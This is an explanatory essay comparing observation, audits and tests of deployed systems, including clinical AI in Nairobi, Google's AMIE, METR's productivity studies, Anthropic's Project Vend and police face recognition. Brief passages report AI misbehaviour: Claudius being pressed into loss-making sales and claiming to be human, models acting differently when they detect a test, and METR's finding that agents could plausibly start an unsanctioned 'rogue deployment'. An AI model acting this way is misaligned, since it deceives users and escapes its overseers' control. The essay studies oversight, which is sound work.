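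*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The trial compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579.

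For the clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and logged the warnings it would have given. This let Penda calculate a "left in red" rate for both groups, the share of visits in which the software's last response on at least one part of the case was red. Fixing the problem would trigger a new check, which would usually come back yellow or green.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't. Penda's reviewers thought most of the warnings were good, so its staff went to every clinic to shadow clinicians. They found the responses were arriving too late to be useful, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Tests before launch had not revealed this. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average wait to under three seconds.

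Conversations with clinicians also showed that some wrote their notes after the patient had left the room, so a warning about a medicine could appear when the patient was already at the pharmacy. Even an immediate warning could be awkward. Penda had learned from earlier testing that clinicians disliked going back on a plan they had just explained to a patient.

From March, Penda coached clinicians to respond to the warnings. It asked them to write their notes during the visit, and a respected colleague at each clinic gave weekly feedback. Managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers' rates, which surprised many clinicians.

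| | First month | With coaching, from March |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, clinicians without it | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors with the tool | 6%, not significant | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors with the tool | 4%, not significant | 13% |

A warning can prevent an error only if the clinician sees it in time and acts on it, so it makes sense that the benefit grew as fewer warnings went unheeded. But the software also became faster and its prompts improved during the first month, and Korom and colleagues can't separate their effects from that of the coaching. The difference could also be due to chance. If the true effect on treatment errors had been the same in both periods, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time.

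The left-in-red rate has some outside support. Doctors who didn't know about the tool rated a sample of the notes and found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment plan was left in red, compared with 34% where it ended green. But a red light at the end of a visit could mean that the clinician hadn't seen the warning, hadn't read it, or had read it and disagreed. One clinician complained that the software kept flagging injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A manager who saw only the rate wouldn't know the clinician's reason for overriding the warning, and might coach the clinician to follow it.

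Clinicians under pressure to lower their rate might also learn to write notes that pass the software's checks. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The doctors judged errors from these notes and never saw the patients, so some of the improvement may reflect better note-writing rather than better care.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of notes and found 22% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult, while the doctors found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly. GPT-4.1's grading wasn't careless, since it agreed with the doctors slightly more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

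Two of the patients whose cases Penda reviewed died. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. It issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the first month, when red warnings didn't always appear on the screen and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody could tell whether the clinician had seen them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without access to the tool. It was running silently and logged red warnings in that case too, but didn't show them to the clinician.

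Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered the survey at the end. All 36 said it had improved their care, and 75% said "substantially". When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain this difference.

### The same tool without extra coaching

A trial designed mainly to test whether patients benefited began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They added no incentives to use the tool. PATH sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation paid for it, according to Michigan Public's *This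 AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care, or a death. The rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the patients and those without it saw 401. One of the trial's authors says detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000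 patients.

Doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The doctors thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. The earlier study, which had extra coaching, didn't find a significant benefit to patients either, so the lack of coaching in this trial may not explain its result.

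Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says she finds the advice helpful about half the time. In one visit, a yellow alert prompted her to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Cases like this may be the best reason to use the tool, but they are too rare to change the average outcome across thousands of visits for coughs and fevers.

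### Doctors watching a chatbot in Boston

A doctor watched every consultation in a trial of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, whereas most of those in Nairobi had no observer. AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran at a primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. One hundred patients typed to AMIE from a computer up to five days before an urgent appointment, and their doctors then received a transcript and a summary. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients had been waiting too long for replies.

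Seven hospital doctors took turns supervising the conversations through a shared screen. They were to stop a conversation if they saw a danger to the patient or to someone else, serious distress, or advice that could cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop, but they never had to. They made remarks to patients three times, once to correct AMIE when it referred to a past operation as if it were still to come.

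This is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. Even if three in every 100 conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 would have no stops about 5% of the time. The researchers had also excluded patients with emergencies, pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health, for whom a mistake could be especially dangerous.

The supervision affected the trial. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging the chatbot with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe. Sharing a screen also required a laptop or desktop computer, so people who had only a phone couldn't take part. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and some needed a lot of help to get started.

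Google's parent company paid for the study, and many of the authors worked for Google. The supervisors worked for the hospital, which makes them more independent than Google's observers in the Thai clinics. Some supervisors also belonged to the panel that rated AMIE's conversations, but the researchers made sure that none rated a conversation they had supervised.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Doctors who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found them about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own doctors, but less practical and more wasteful. Google had already tested AMIE on actors playing patients. Such tests can measure diagnostic accuracy quite well, but they were a worse guide to trust. Fewer than half of the real patients felt that AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information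 confidential, and these ratings were consistently lower than those from the actors, who had no medical secrets at stake.

In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors at the clinic returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. They returned no survey for another 38 visits, and may have been even less likely to read the material before those.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

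The clinicians at Penda overwhelmingly liked a tool whose warnings they often ignored. Programmers in another trial misjudged their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for and had them record their screens.

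Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Yet the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) notes. They could easily get this wrong, because someone who does a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Randomly deciding which tasks allow AI makes it possible to compare times with and without it across many tasks.

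The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who needed little help with their own code. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with more programmers and better tools. Dubach reports that it included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error include no effect.

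METR (2026) considers even these estimates unreliable, because a growing number of programmers refused to join a study that required them to do some of their work without AI. Those who refuse are probably those who benefit most. Suppose AI saves half of all programmers 40% of their time and does nothing for the rest. The average saving is 20%, but if everyone in the first group stays away, the experiment will measure zero. The same bias arises on a smaller scale when participants hold back the tasks for which they most want AI. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up could be much larger than it measured, and it is changing the study's design.

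Surveying programmers instead would avoid the refusals, but would bring back the original problem of programmers misjudging themselves. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by two in March 2026. March 2025 was in the middle of the experiment that had measured a slowdown. Both results can be right, since the respondents were different people and were estimating value rather than speed. METR doubts the size of the estimates, though. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers had judged themselves in 2025. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR used the company's internal data.

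Records of work can also show when a tool creates extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 programmers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individuals were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A programmer may sincerely report saving time while a colleague spends longer checking the result. As with the nurses at Duke, much of the work that makes the system usable is done by people who weren't counted as its users.

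These figures come from logs of ordinary work, not an experiment, so other changes at the companies could explain part of the increase. The figures also don't show how reviewers use the extra time, which they may spend finding serious faults or struggling to understand code that nobody on the team wrote.

### A shop with real customers

The people in these trials were mostly trying to make the AI useful, but customers at a small shop in San Francisco had other aims. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop in its office for about a month in 2025. Its partner was Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

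The model, called Claudius, had to choose stock, set prices and avoid going bankrupt. Willison's *Project Vend* lists its tools, including web search, a way to keep notes, and access to Slack, Anthropic's staff messaging system, where customers could talk to it.

Claudius, the language model running the shop, lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic reports that mischievous employees goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. These sales would look like bad pricing in the shop's accounts, but the messages between Claudius and its customers show that people kept pressing it until it agreed.

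Andon Labs also has a simulated vending business for testing models, called Vending-Bench, according to IntuitionLabs. A simulation is easy to repeat and can put every model under the same conditions, so it is the better way to compare how well models manage stock over a long period. But simulated customers behave only as their designers specified. The staff at Anthropic wanted snacks and tungsten, and they also tested what they could persuade the shopkeeper to do. A live trial is a good way to discover this kind of behaviour, which designers can then add to a simulation.

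Anthropic's staff were unusual customers. They knew a lot about language models and had little to lose by teasing one, so they probably found more weaknesses in a month than ordinary shop customers would have. Anthropic also owned the model, hosted the trial and decided what to publish. Its account, like Google's from Thailand, is credible because it embarrasses the company that published it, but it may be just as incomplete.

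For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and gave Claudius an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, that set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable and largely stopped having loss-making weeks, but The Decoder also saw deep flaws in the agents' ability to work without people. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from the profit whether the CEO helped or the better model would have made a profit without it.

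Anthropic and Andon Labs ran another version of the shop trial in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Journalists are at least as likely as engineers to test the AI shopkeeper's limits, and the newspaper can publish what they find without Anthropic's permission.

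## What observers and audits each catch, and how far observers can be trusted

The Wall Street Journal's reporters weren't fully independent observers, because they were customers of the shop in their newsroom. Many of the people who watched the other trials weren't fully independent either. The table gives a main finding from each case and what an audit or technical test of the same system reported about it. "Never asked" means that no known audit or test examined the matter, not that one examined it and missed the finding.

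| Case | Who watched, and how much | A main finding | What audits or tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| London police, 2018–19 | A sociologist, six deployments | Officers began stops before colleagues had finished judging the alert | Never asked: the tests covered the software |
| South Wales Police, 2017–18 | Up to six researchers, about 37 hours at live deployments | The software froze in crowds | Not in the published summary of the 2025 audit, which came years later |
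| Essex Police, 2024–26 | Nobody who has published on the operators | None | Two tests measured recognition but not officers' judgement |
| Eye screening in Thailand | Mostly Google staff, 11 clinics over eight months | Nurses struggled to take usable photographs and discouraged some patients | Found in part: a test had excluded 15% of stored images |
| Sepsis alerts at Duke | An anthropologist, about 15 hours on the wards, plus interviews | Nurses worked hard to get doctors to listen | Never asked, though Duke's own interviews agreed |
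| Radiology at a US hospital | Academics, three departments | Two departments made little use of the tools' answers | Never asked |
| Chest scans in England, 2024 | Academics, 57 meetings and other activities | Approvals and training took up a great deal of staff time | Never asked |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Nobody; investigators reconstructed the crash | The driver looked down for a third of the time the car was moving | Missed: Uber seldom reviewed its video |
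| Driverless cars in San Francisco | Fire crews, at least 55 reports | Cars blocked fire engines | Unknown: the companies didn't disclose their data |
| Waymo in Austin | Cameras on school buses | Cars passed stopped buses | Missed: violations continued after Waymo said it had fixed the software |
| Clinics in Nairobi, 2025 | The clinics' own staff, visits to every site | Warnings arrived too late to be useful | Missed: tests before the launch hadn't revealed the delay |
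| Medical chatbot in Boston, 2025 | Seven doctors, 100 conversations | No conversation needed stopping | Never asked: earlier tests used actors |
| Anthropic's shop, 2025 | The developer and its partner, about a month | Customers talked the model into selling at a loss | Never asked |

In six of the 13 cases, nobody had asked an auditor or tester the observers' question. In Tempe, Austin and Nairobi, the clearest examples of a check missing a problem it should have found, the company was checking its own system. None of the cases shows an observer finding a problem that an independent auditor had looked for and missed, so the evidence that audits miss things mostly shows that their remit is narrow.

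These cases aren't a random sample, either. An anthropologist who spends months in a hospital and finds that everyone uses the software as intended has little to publish, so the table probably makes observation look more productive than it usually is.

### Which findings needed someone on the spot

Audits can detect operators' deference to software if the system keeps the right records. In London, a log of when each alert appeared, when someone decided on it and when the stop began would have let an auditor count the stops that started too early. Auditors could also insert alerts they know to be wrong, see whether operators reject them, and cancel any that operators accept before officers can leave the van to act on them. Essex would be a good place to try this, since its records don't show whether its operators would catch a mistake.

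Auditors who work only from documents will find it harder to learn why officers defer to the software. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that 35% of people named proper officer training as a top factor in regulating police face recognition. An auditor can confirm that training took place, but one who read only the standard instructions for London's briefings would have missed the praise for the software also given at those briefings.

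Workarounds and unrecorded labour are difficult for auditors to detect because the records leave them out. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, the Met put the cost of software and hardware for its trials at £240,000 and said it had no record of other costs for preparation or staff time. The total therefore leaves out the work of officers who retyped records for the watchlists. A good auditor would report the omission, but would have to watch the work or ask about it to learn how large it was. In Thailand, an auditor could have compared each clinic's appointments with the list of patients in the study and perhaps noticed that people from distant villages were missing, but only the nurses could have explained why.

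Of the problems observers find, equipment failures are the easiest for an audit to catch as well. Software can record when it last processed a face, which would have exposed the freeze in Cardiff, and a test with many simultaneous users would have exposed the slow warnings in Nairobi. But an audit can catch these failures only if it covers the equipment that fails. Fussey and Murray report that radios repeatedly failed inside the London van during two deployments, which shortened the time for judging alerts. A radio isn't part of a face recognition system, so an auditor of the software would have had no reason to test one. In South Wales, the force had hoped to give officers a phone app for searching their own pictures, and Davies and colleagues record that it failed during several deployments.

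Auditors are well placed to find drift from a system's stated purpose, because they can compare what an organisation promised with what it did. Part of the London study was an audit of this kind. Murray led an analysis of the force's legal documents, and he and Fussey found no effective consideration of alternatives to the cameras and no clear criteria for putting someone on the watchlist. Fussey could add what officers heard on the day at the Stratford briefings, which justified the cameras as a way to detect, deter and disrupt crime, and to deliberately push it elsewhere. Each of these aims would need its own legal justification.

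Some drift also happened away from the cameras. In Romford, security guards caught two suspected shoplifters who had not come within the cameras' range. An officer scanned their faces with a handheld device and compared them with the watchlist, but neither was on it. An arrest record would show two people held for shoplifting. An auditor would learn of the scans only if the device had kept a log and somebody thought to ask for it.

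Records are least likely to show effects on bystanders, because bystanders aren't users of the system and often aren't its targets. At the first Stratford deployment, police were running a separate operation nearby with a knife arch, a walk-through metal detector. Officers stopped a man because of how he reacted to the arch and decided he had done nothing wrong. Minutes later, the face recognition software matched him to the wrong person, and he had to prove his identity to a different team. Each operation's records would show one brief stop. An auditor could have found the double stop by combining the two sets of records, but the people on the street noticed it immediately.

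### What tests and audits do better

Observers are unlikely to see rare errors. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year. Garbett counted 231 deployments in 2025, or about one false alert for every 19 deployments. Someone who repeated Fussey's six days of observation that year would have had about a 27% chance of seeing even one false alert. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to attend about 58 deployments. A test with a very long watchlist can, in a few days, produce enough errors to study. An observer could still have helped check whether the force counted every false alert, but would have learned little about why false alerts happen.

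Detecting demographic differences also takes large numbers of people. Cardiff's researchers saw no overt racial discrimination, but they warned that this might reflect who was on the watchlists. The software matched only 17 people from ethnic minorities during their study, excluding the Champions League, which is too few to estimate a difference in error rates. The laboratory test of Essex's software found a gap of 3.2 points between black and white volunteers. If each volunteer had walked past the cameras once, the testers would have needed nearly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Repeated walks reduce that number, but it would still be far more than an observer could follow.

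Regulators can miss such differences too. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner writes that the regulator had only just learned of "historical bias" in the software police use to search the Police National Database. She was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The regulator had been monitoring police face recognition since 2016. Bias of this kind shows up in a technical test, and an auditor who doesn't run one has to rely on the organisation to pass on the results.

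Judging whether a system complies with the law mainly requires reading documents. Fussey and Murray declined to comment on data protection law, the main subject of the ICO's audits, because they weren't experts in it. They did think it "highly possible" that a court would find the London trials unlawful under human rights law, but no court has ruled on those trials. The Court of Appeal found against South Wales Police in 2020, and the High Court found for the Met in 2026 over its later policy. Observers can give a court facts about particular stops, but much of the argument in these cases concerned what the forces' policies allowed.

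Records are also much better than observation for comparing outcomes across many sites, which an observer on one ward can't do. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of research on formal inspection schemes for hospitals, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study concluded that accreditation did harm overall. In some of these studies, hospitals that complied more closely with the standards had lower death rates. This doesn't prove that inspection saves lives, because a well-run hospital may both pass inspections and look after its patients, and the comparative studies of death rates came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish.

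### How much a few days can prove

Officers confirmed eight of the 42 London alerts as correct, or 19%. Another six days of the same operation would have given a somewhat different figure by chance alone. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval, which for a share *p* of *n* cases runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 8/42 and *n* = 42, this gives 21.6% plus or minus 11.7 points, or about 10% to 33%. The trials therefore do show that officers could confirm only a minority of alerts, but they can't distinguish a system in which officers could confirm one alert in ten from one in which they could confirm one in three.

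The interval allows only for chance, not for the 20 alerts that nobody checked, some of which may have been correct. If we use only the 22 people whose identity officers checked, the share of correct matches is 36% and the interval runs from 20% to 57%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the alerts on any one day shared the same light, watchlist and officers, so they weren't really independent.

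A simpler rule applies when an observer never sees an event. If the event has a probability *p* of happening in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An event that never happened in 300 cases could therefore have a true rate as high as about 1%. The rule gives too high a figure for very small samples. For six deployments it gives 50%, while the exact answer is 39%. Something that happened on more than a third of all deployment days could therefore have been absent from all six that Fussey attended.

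Much larger totals have the same limit. Essex Police's first 22 deployments after the restart produced no recorded false matches among 353,000 faces, so the true rate could be as high as about one in 118,000 faces. That is a strong result for passers-by, but there were only 173 alerts, and as many as one in 58 alerts could be false in the long run. The totals also leave more doubt about minorities than about the public as a whole. If one group made up 5% of the passers-by, the true rate for its members could be as high as about one in 5,900 faces.

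It also matters who counted the false positives. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) attributes these results to an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory and says that "evaluators reported no false positives". The laboratory can't have reported this, because it published its test, which used footage from 2022, in March, before the deployments began in April. Biometric Update attributes the same result to a company announcement. A reader of the ID Tech Wire summary would think that an independent body had checked the results of the deployments.

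Essex Police tells the public that neither of its two studies found evidence of the software wrongly flagging some groups more than others. This is true of the laboratory's test, but that test produced so few false alerts that it could hardly have shown even a serious bias. At the force's threshold, only three volunteers triggered false alerts, and two of them were black. Black people made up 28% of the volunteers, so at least two of the three would be black about 19% of the time by chance alone.

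Campaigners can also read too much into small numbers. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) calls the results of the rail police's pilot "laughable". The software scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was wrong. A single false alert is compatible with almost any long-run error rate among alerts. The lack of correct alerts is better evidence against the pilot, although it may mean only that few wanted people passed through the stations.

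### People behave differently when watched

Hospitals have measured observer effects more carefully than police forces have, because they care a great deal about whether staff clean their hands. They usually check by sending an observer with a clipboard. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a test in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo, where infrared sensors also counted the occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands and recorded whether they did.

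| Who was counting | Occasions | Cleaned their hands |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 484 | 64.7% |
| Sensors, with the observers present | 490 | 70.6% |
| Sensors, with no observer present | 26,421 | 40.3% |

Staff cleaned their hands 24 to 30 percentage points less often when nobody was watching, depending on which of the first two figures is used for comparison. The comparison is imperfect because the sensors ran day and night, so the lower figure may partly reflect night shifts, and because the hospital had upgraded the system by then. In the first two rows, humans and sensors watching the same rooms at the same time disagreed by six points, so an observer can be wrong even about behaviour that observation hasn't changed.

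Other hospitals have also found large effects. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* cites a study in which the hand hygiene rate was three times as high under direct observation as under electronic monitoring. It also reports that the size of the difference depends on how many chances there are to observe the behaviour, how rarely staff normally do it, and how easy it is to do. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* used hand sanitiser dispensers with Wi-Fi in another intensive care unit. Ten observation periods over five weeks were enough for a statistically significant result. But a dispenser can't measure how often someone should have used it, so the researchers had to assume a standard patient, although real patients' needs varied widely.

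The conditions are a useful guide for a police van or a clinic, even though these percentages don't transfer. An Uber safety driver could have put a phone away in a second, but a nurse at Duke couldn't so easily make a doctor more willing to listen. Being observed doesn't affect some findings. A laptop in Cardiff overloaded because the crowd was large, and a researcher's presence made no difference. Some newer AI models, however, do behave differently when they detect a test.

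How being watched changes people's behaviour depends on what they think the observer wants. Everyone in a hospital knows they are expected to clean their hands. In London, officers knew they were supposed to use their own judgement, so being watched may have made them more careful. They accepted 62% of the alerts, and might have accepted more without Fussey in the van, in which case his criticism was too mild. But if officers wanted to show visitors a successful trial, they might have made more stops than usual, which would make his criticism too harsh. He couldn't settle this because he had no record of the same officers working unobserved.

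The officers' growing willingness to reject alerts is similarly ambiguous. He and Murray put it down to confidence, but by the first rejection he had spent two full days in the control room and talked with officers about their work. His questions may have encouraged them to look harder at the next match. Logs from the earlier deployments might have helped to separate the two explanations.

Bad behaviour under observation is generally stronger evidence than good behaviour. Operators in Cardiff read out similarity scores in front of researchers although their trainers had told them to ignore the scores, so they probably did it at other times too. The finding that they sometimes let a person go when they disagreed needs more caution. An observer who sees no workarounds learns very little, because staff may have avoided them that day. Anthropic's shop is an exception, because knowing they were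 part of an experiment probably made its customers behave worse.

### Who gets in, and what they bring with them

An observer usually needs permission, and an organisation in trouble can refuse it, as one hospital network in the English chest-scan programme did. The observed sites are therefore likely to be better run than the rest. Observers may also have to arrange their visits in advance. In Cardiff, the researchers told operators to expect them at any time and place during the week of the Champions League final. For later events, they arranged each session with the officers running the project, who could have prepared for it. One researcher observed all four later events, for a total of 17 hours.

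Auditors and testers depend on the same goodwill. The ICO audited Essex Police with the force's consent, and an organisation can commission more than one test. The Home Office recommended the laboratory's study, according to minutes of the county's data ethics committee published by ecda, a local data partnership. The study was supposed to help the force choose settings that would minimise the bias Cambridge had found. Asking for a second opinion is reasonable, and Essex Police deserves credit for making both studies public. A force that published only the more favourable study would mislead people without stating anything false.

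People who spend weeks with a team tend to come to share its point of view. Fussey and Murray thank the Met's staff for being "consistently professional" and open, and they sometimes give officers the benefit of the doubt, for instance by suggesting an innocent reason why a debriefing had left out a stop that campaigners described. They still published serious criticism. The observers in Cardiff, at Duke and in Thailand had closer ties to the police or the developers, and they reported problems too. Sympathy is more likely to affect how observers explain a problem than whether they mention it. For example, an observer might attribute an officer's hasty decision to a broken radio, when both the haste and the radio may have played a part.

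Observers' prior views can instead make them more critical. Fussey and Murray worked for a research project on human rights, and academics can benefit professionally from a critical finding that attracts attention. The University of Essex's *Report on the police use of facial recognition technology identifies significant concerns* presents their study as research with impact and notes that it jointly won a university award in 2020. It also describes the access the Met gave them as "unprecedented". The Met complained that the study was negative and unbalanced, and a force that felt badly treated might well refuse the next researcher who asks.

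Fussey and Murray printed a table of the time, similarity score, decision and outcome for every alert in Soho and Romford, so readers can recount the alerts without having to settle what the observers privately believed. Someone who favours the technology can use the same table to argue for a higher threshold. Elish and Watkins's account of the nurses' work includes no comparable record, so readers have to trust their choice of quotations, although separate interviews by Duke's researchers support much of the account.

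### Checking the observers

Using several observers helps only if they record their judgements separately. Six researchers covered the Champions League in Cardiff, but they spread out across the city, so they saw more places without checking one another. When two people do watch the same events, the percentage of judgements on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose each judges that 80% of an operator's decisions were careful. If they were guessing at that rate, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they actually agree on 74% of decisions, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, so their shared opinion that the operator was careful would be very weak evidence.

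A fixed coding scheme makes such a comparison possible. For each alert, observers could record how long the decision took, who made it, whether the stop had already begun, and whether anyone mentioned the score. Two people can see these things in the same way, unlike "carefulness". But observers may stop noticing whatever isn't on the form. Street teams barely used their handheld devices in Stratford, so a form based on those first two days might have left the devices out. Officers carrying them turned out to be central in Romford. Fussey and Murray kept their method flexible so that they could follow up surprises. A short form for every alert, with space for open notes, would keep most of the benefits of both approaches.

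Logs are a good check on an observer's memory and on how typical the observed days were. If operators accept 60% of alerts while a researcher is in the van and 85% during the rest of the month, the difference gives a rough measure of the observer effect, provided the days were otherwise similar. The logs also need checking, because an operator who accepts a match may be wrong. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with error rates of up to 32.5% in one and 34% in the other. An observer looking at the same screen could easily make the same mistake as the operator, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a match was correct. Proving it requires an identity check, which police carry out only when they stop someone.

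Visiting without notice prevents staff from preparing, but they will still see the visitor arrive. Staying longer lets them get used to being watched, but the observer may also grow fonder of them. Hospitals have also used covert observers. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared openly and secretly observed hand cleaning to learn how the effect of being watched varies. Covert observation is possible in hospitals because strangers are always walking through the wards, but an observer in a police van would be noticed. Secrecy would also make it harder to ask staff questions, and asking was how researchers learned why nurses in Thailand had turned patients away.

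Continuous recording is often the most practical substitute. The sensors in São Paulo covered more than 50 times as many occasions as the human observers watching alongside them, without needing anyone in the room. But a camera or log has little value if nobody reviews it, as Uber's recordings showed. Staff who know a manager may look at it might also change their behaviour, as they would for a visitor.

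## How observation could be set up for frontier model deployments

Continuous recording is easy to arrange for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but deciding whom to observe is harder. In London, every alert went through one control room, so Fussey could sit beside the officers who judged the alerts. A frontier model may serve millions of people at once, and what an observer learns at a law firm may not apply to a hospital using the same model.

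Many frontier models also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks by running commands and editing files without waiting for instructions. Some work in teams, with one agent dividing up a job and others doing the parts. A programmer can start several agents before lunch and find the work finished afterwards. Nobody watches them in the meantime, and anyone who tried would soon fall behind.

### Where people still make decisions

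People still decide which tasks to give an agent and which files and accounts it can use. Many companies require someone to approve risky steps, such as deleting data, and to review finished work before customers get it. Approving an agent's request is much like judging an alert in a police van. A programmer facing the fortieth request of the day may accept it as readily as the officers in Stratford accepted matches.

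When an agent gets stuck, someone has to take over a half-finished job and work out what the agent has already done. The log may contain every message the agents exchanged, but it won't show how long a programmer spent making sense of them. This is the kind of repair work the nurses did at Duke, and a firm that counts only finished tasks will overlook it.

Observers can also watch how staff handle incidents. In 2026, METR investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators can learn a great deal from logs afterwards, as the NTSB did in Tempe. An observer who had spent weeks with the staff during normal operations could also report whether they usually read the warnings and knew how to stop an agent.

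Some of the most important use of AI happens inside the companies that build it, where staff work with new models before the public can. METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* adds that METR surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. A survey can cover far more people than an observer can, but METR's own trial with programmers is a good reason not to rely on surveys alone.

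### METR at Anthropic

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is probably the closest anyone has come to independent observation of a frontier developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team also reviewed test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys.

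METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

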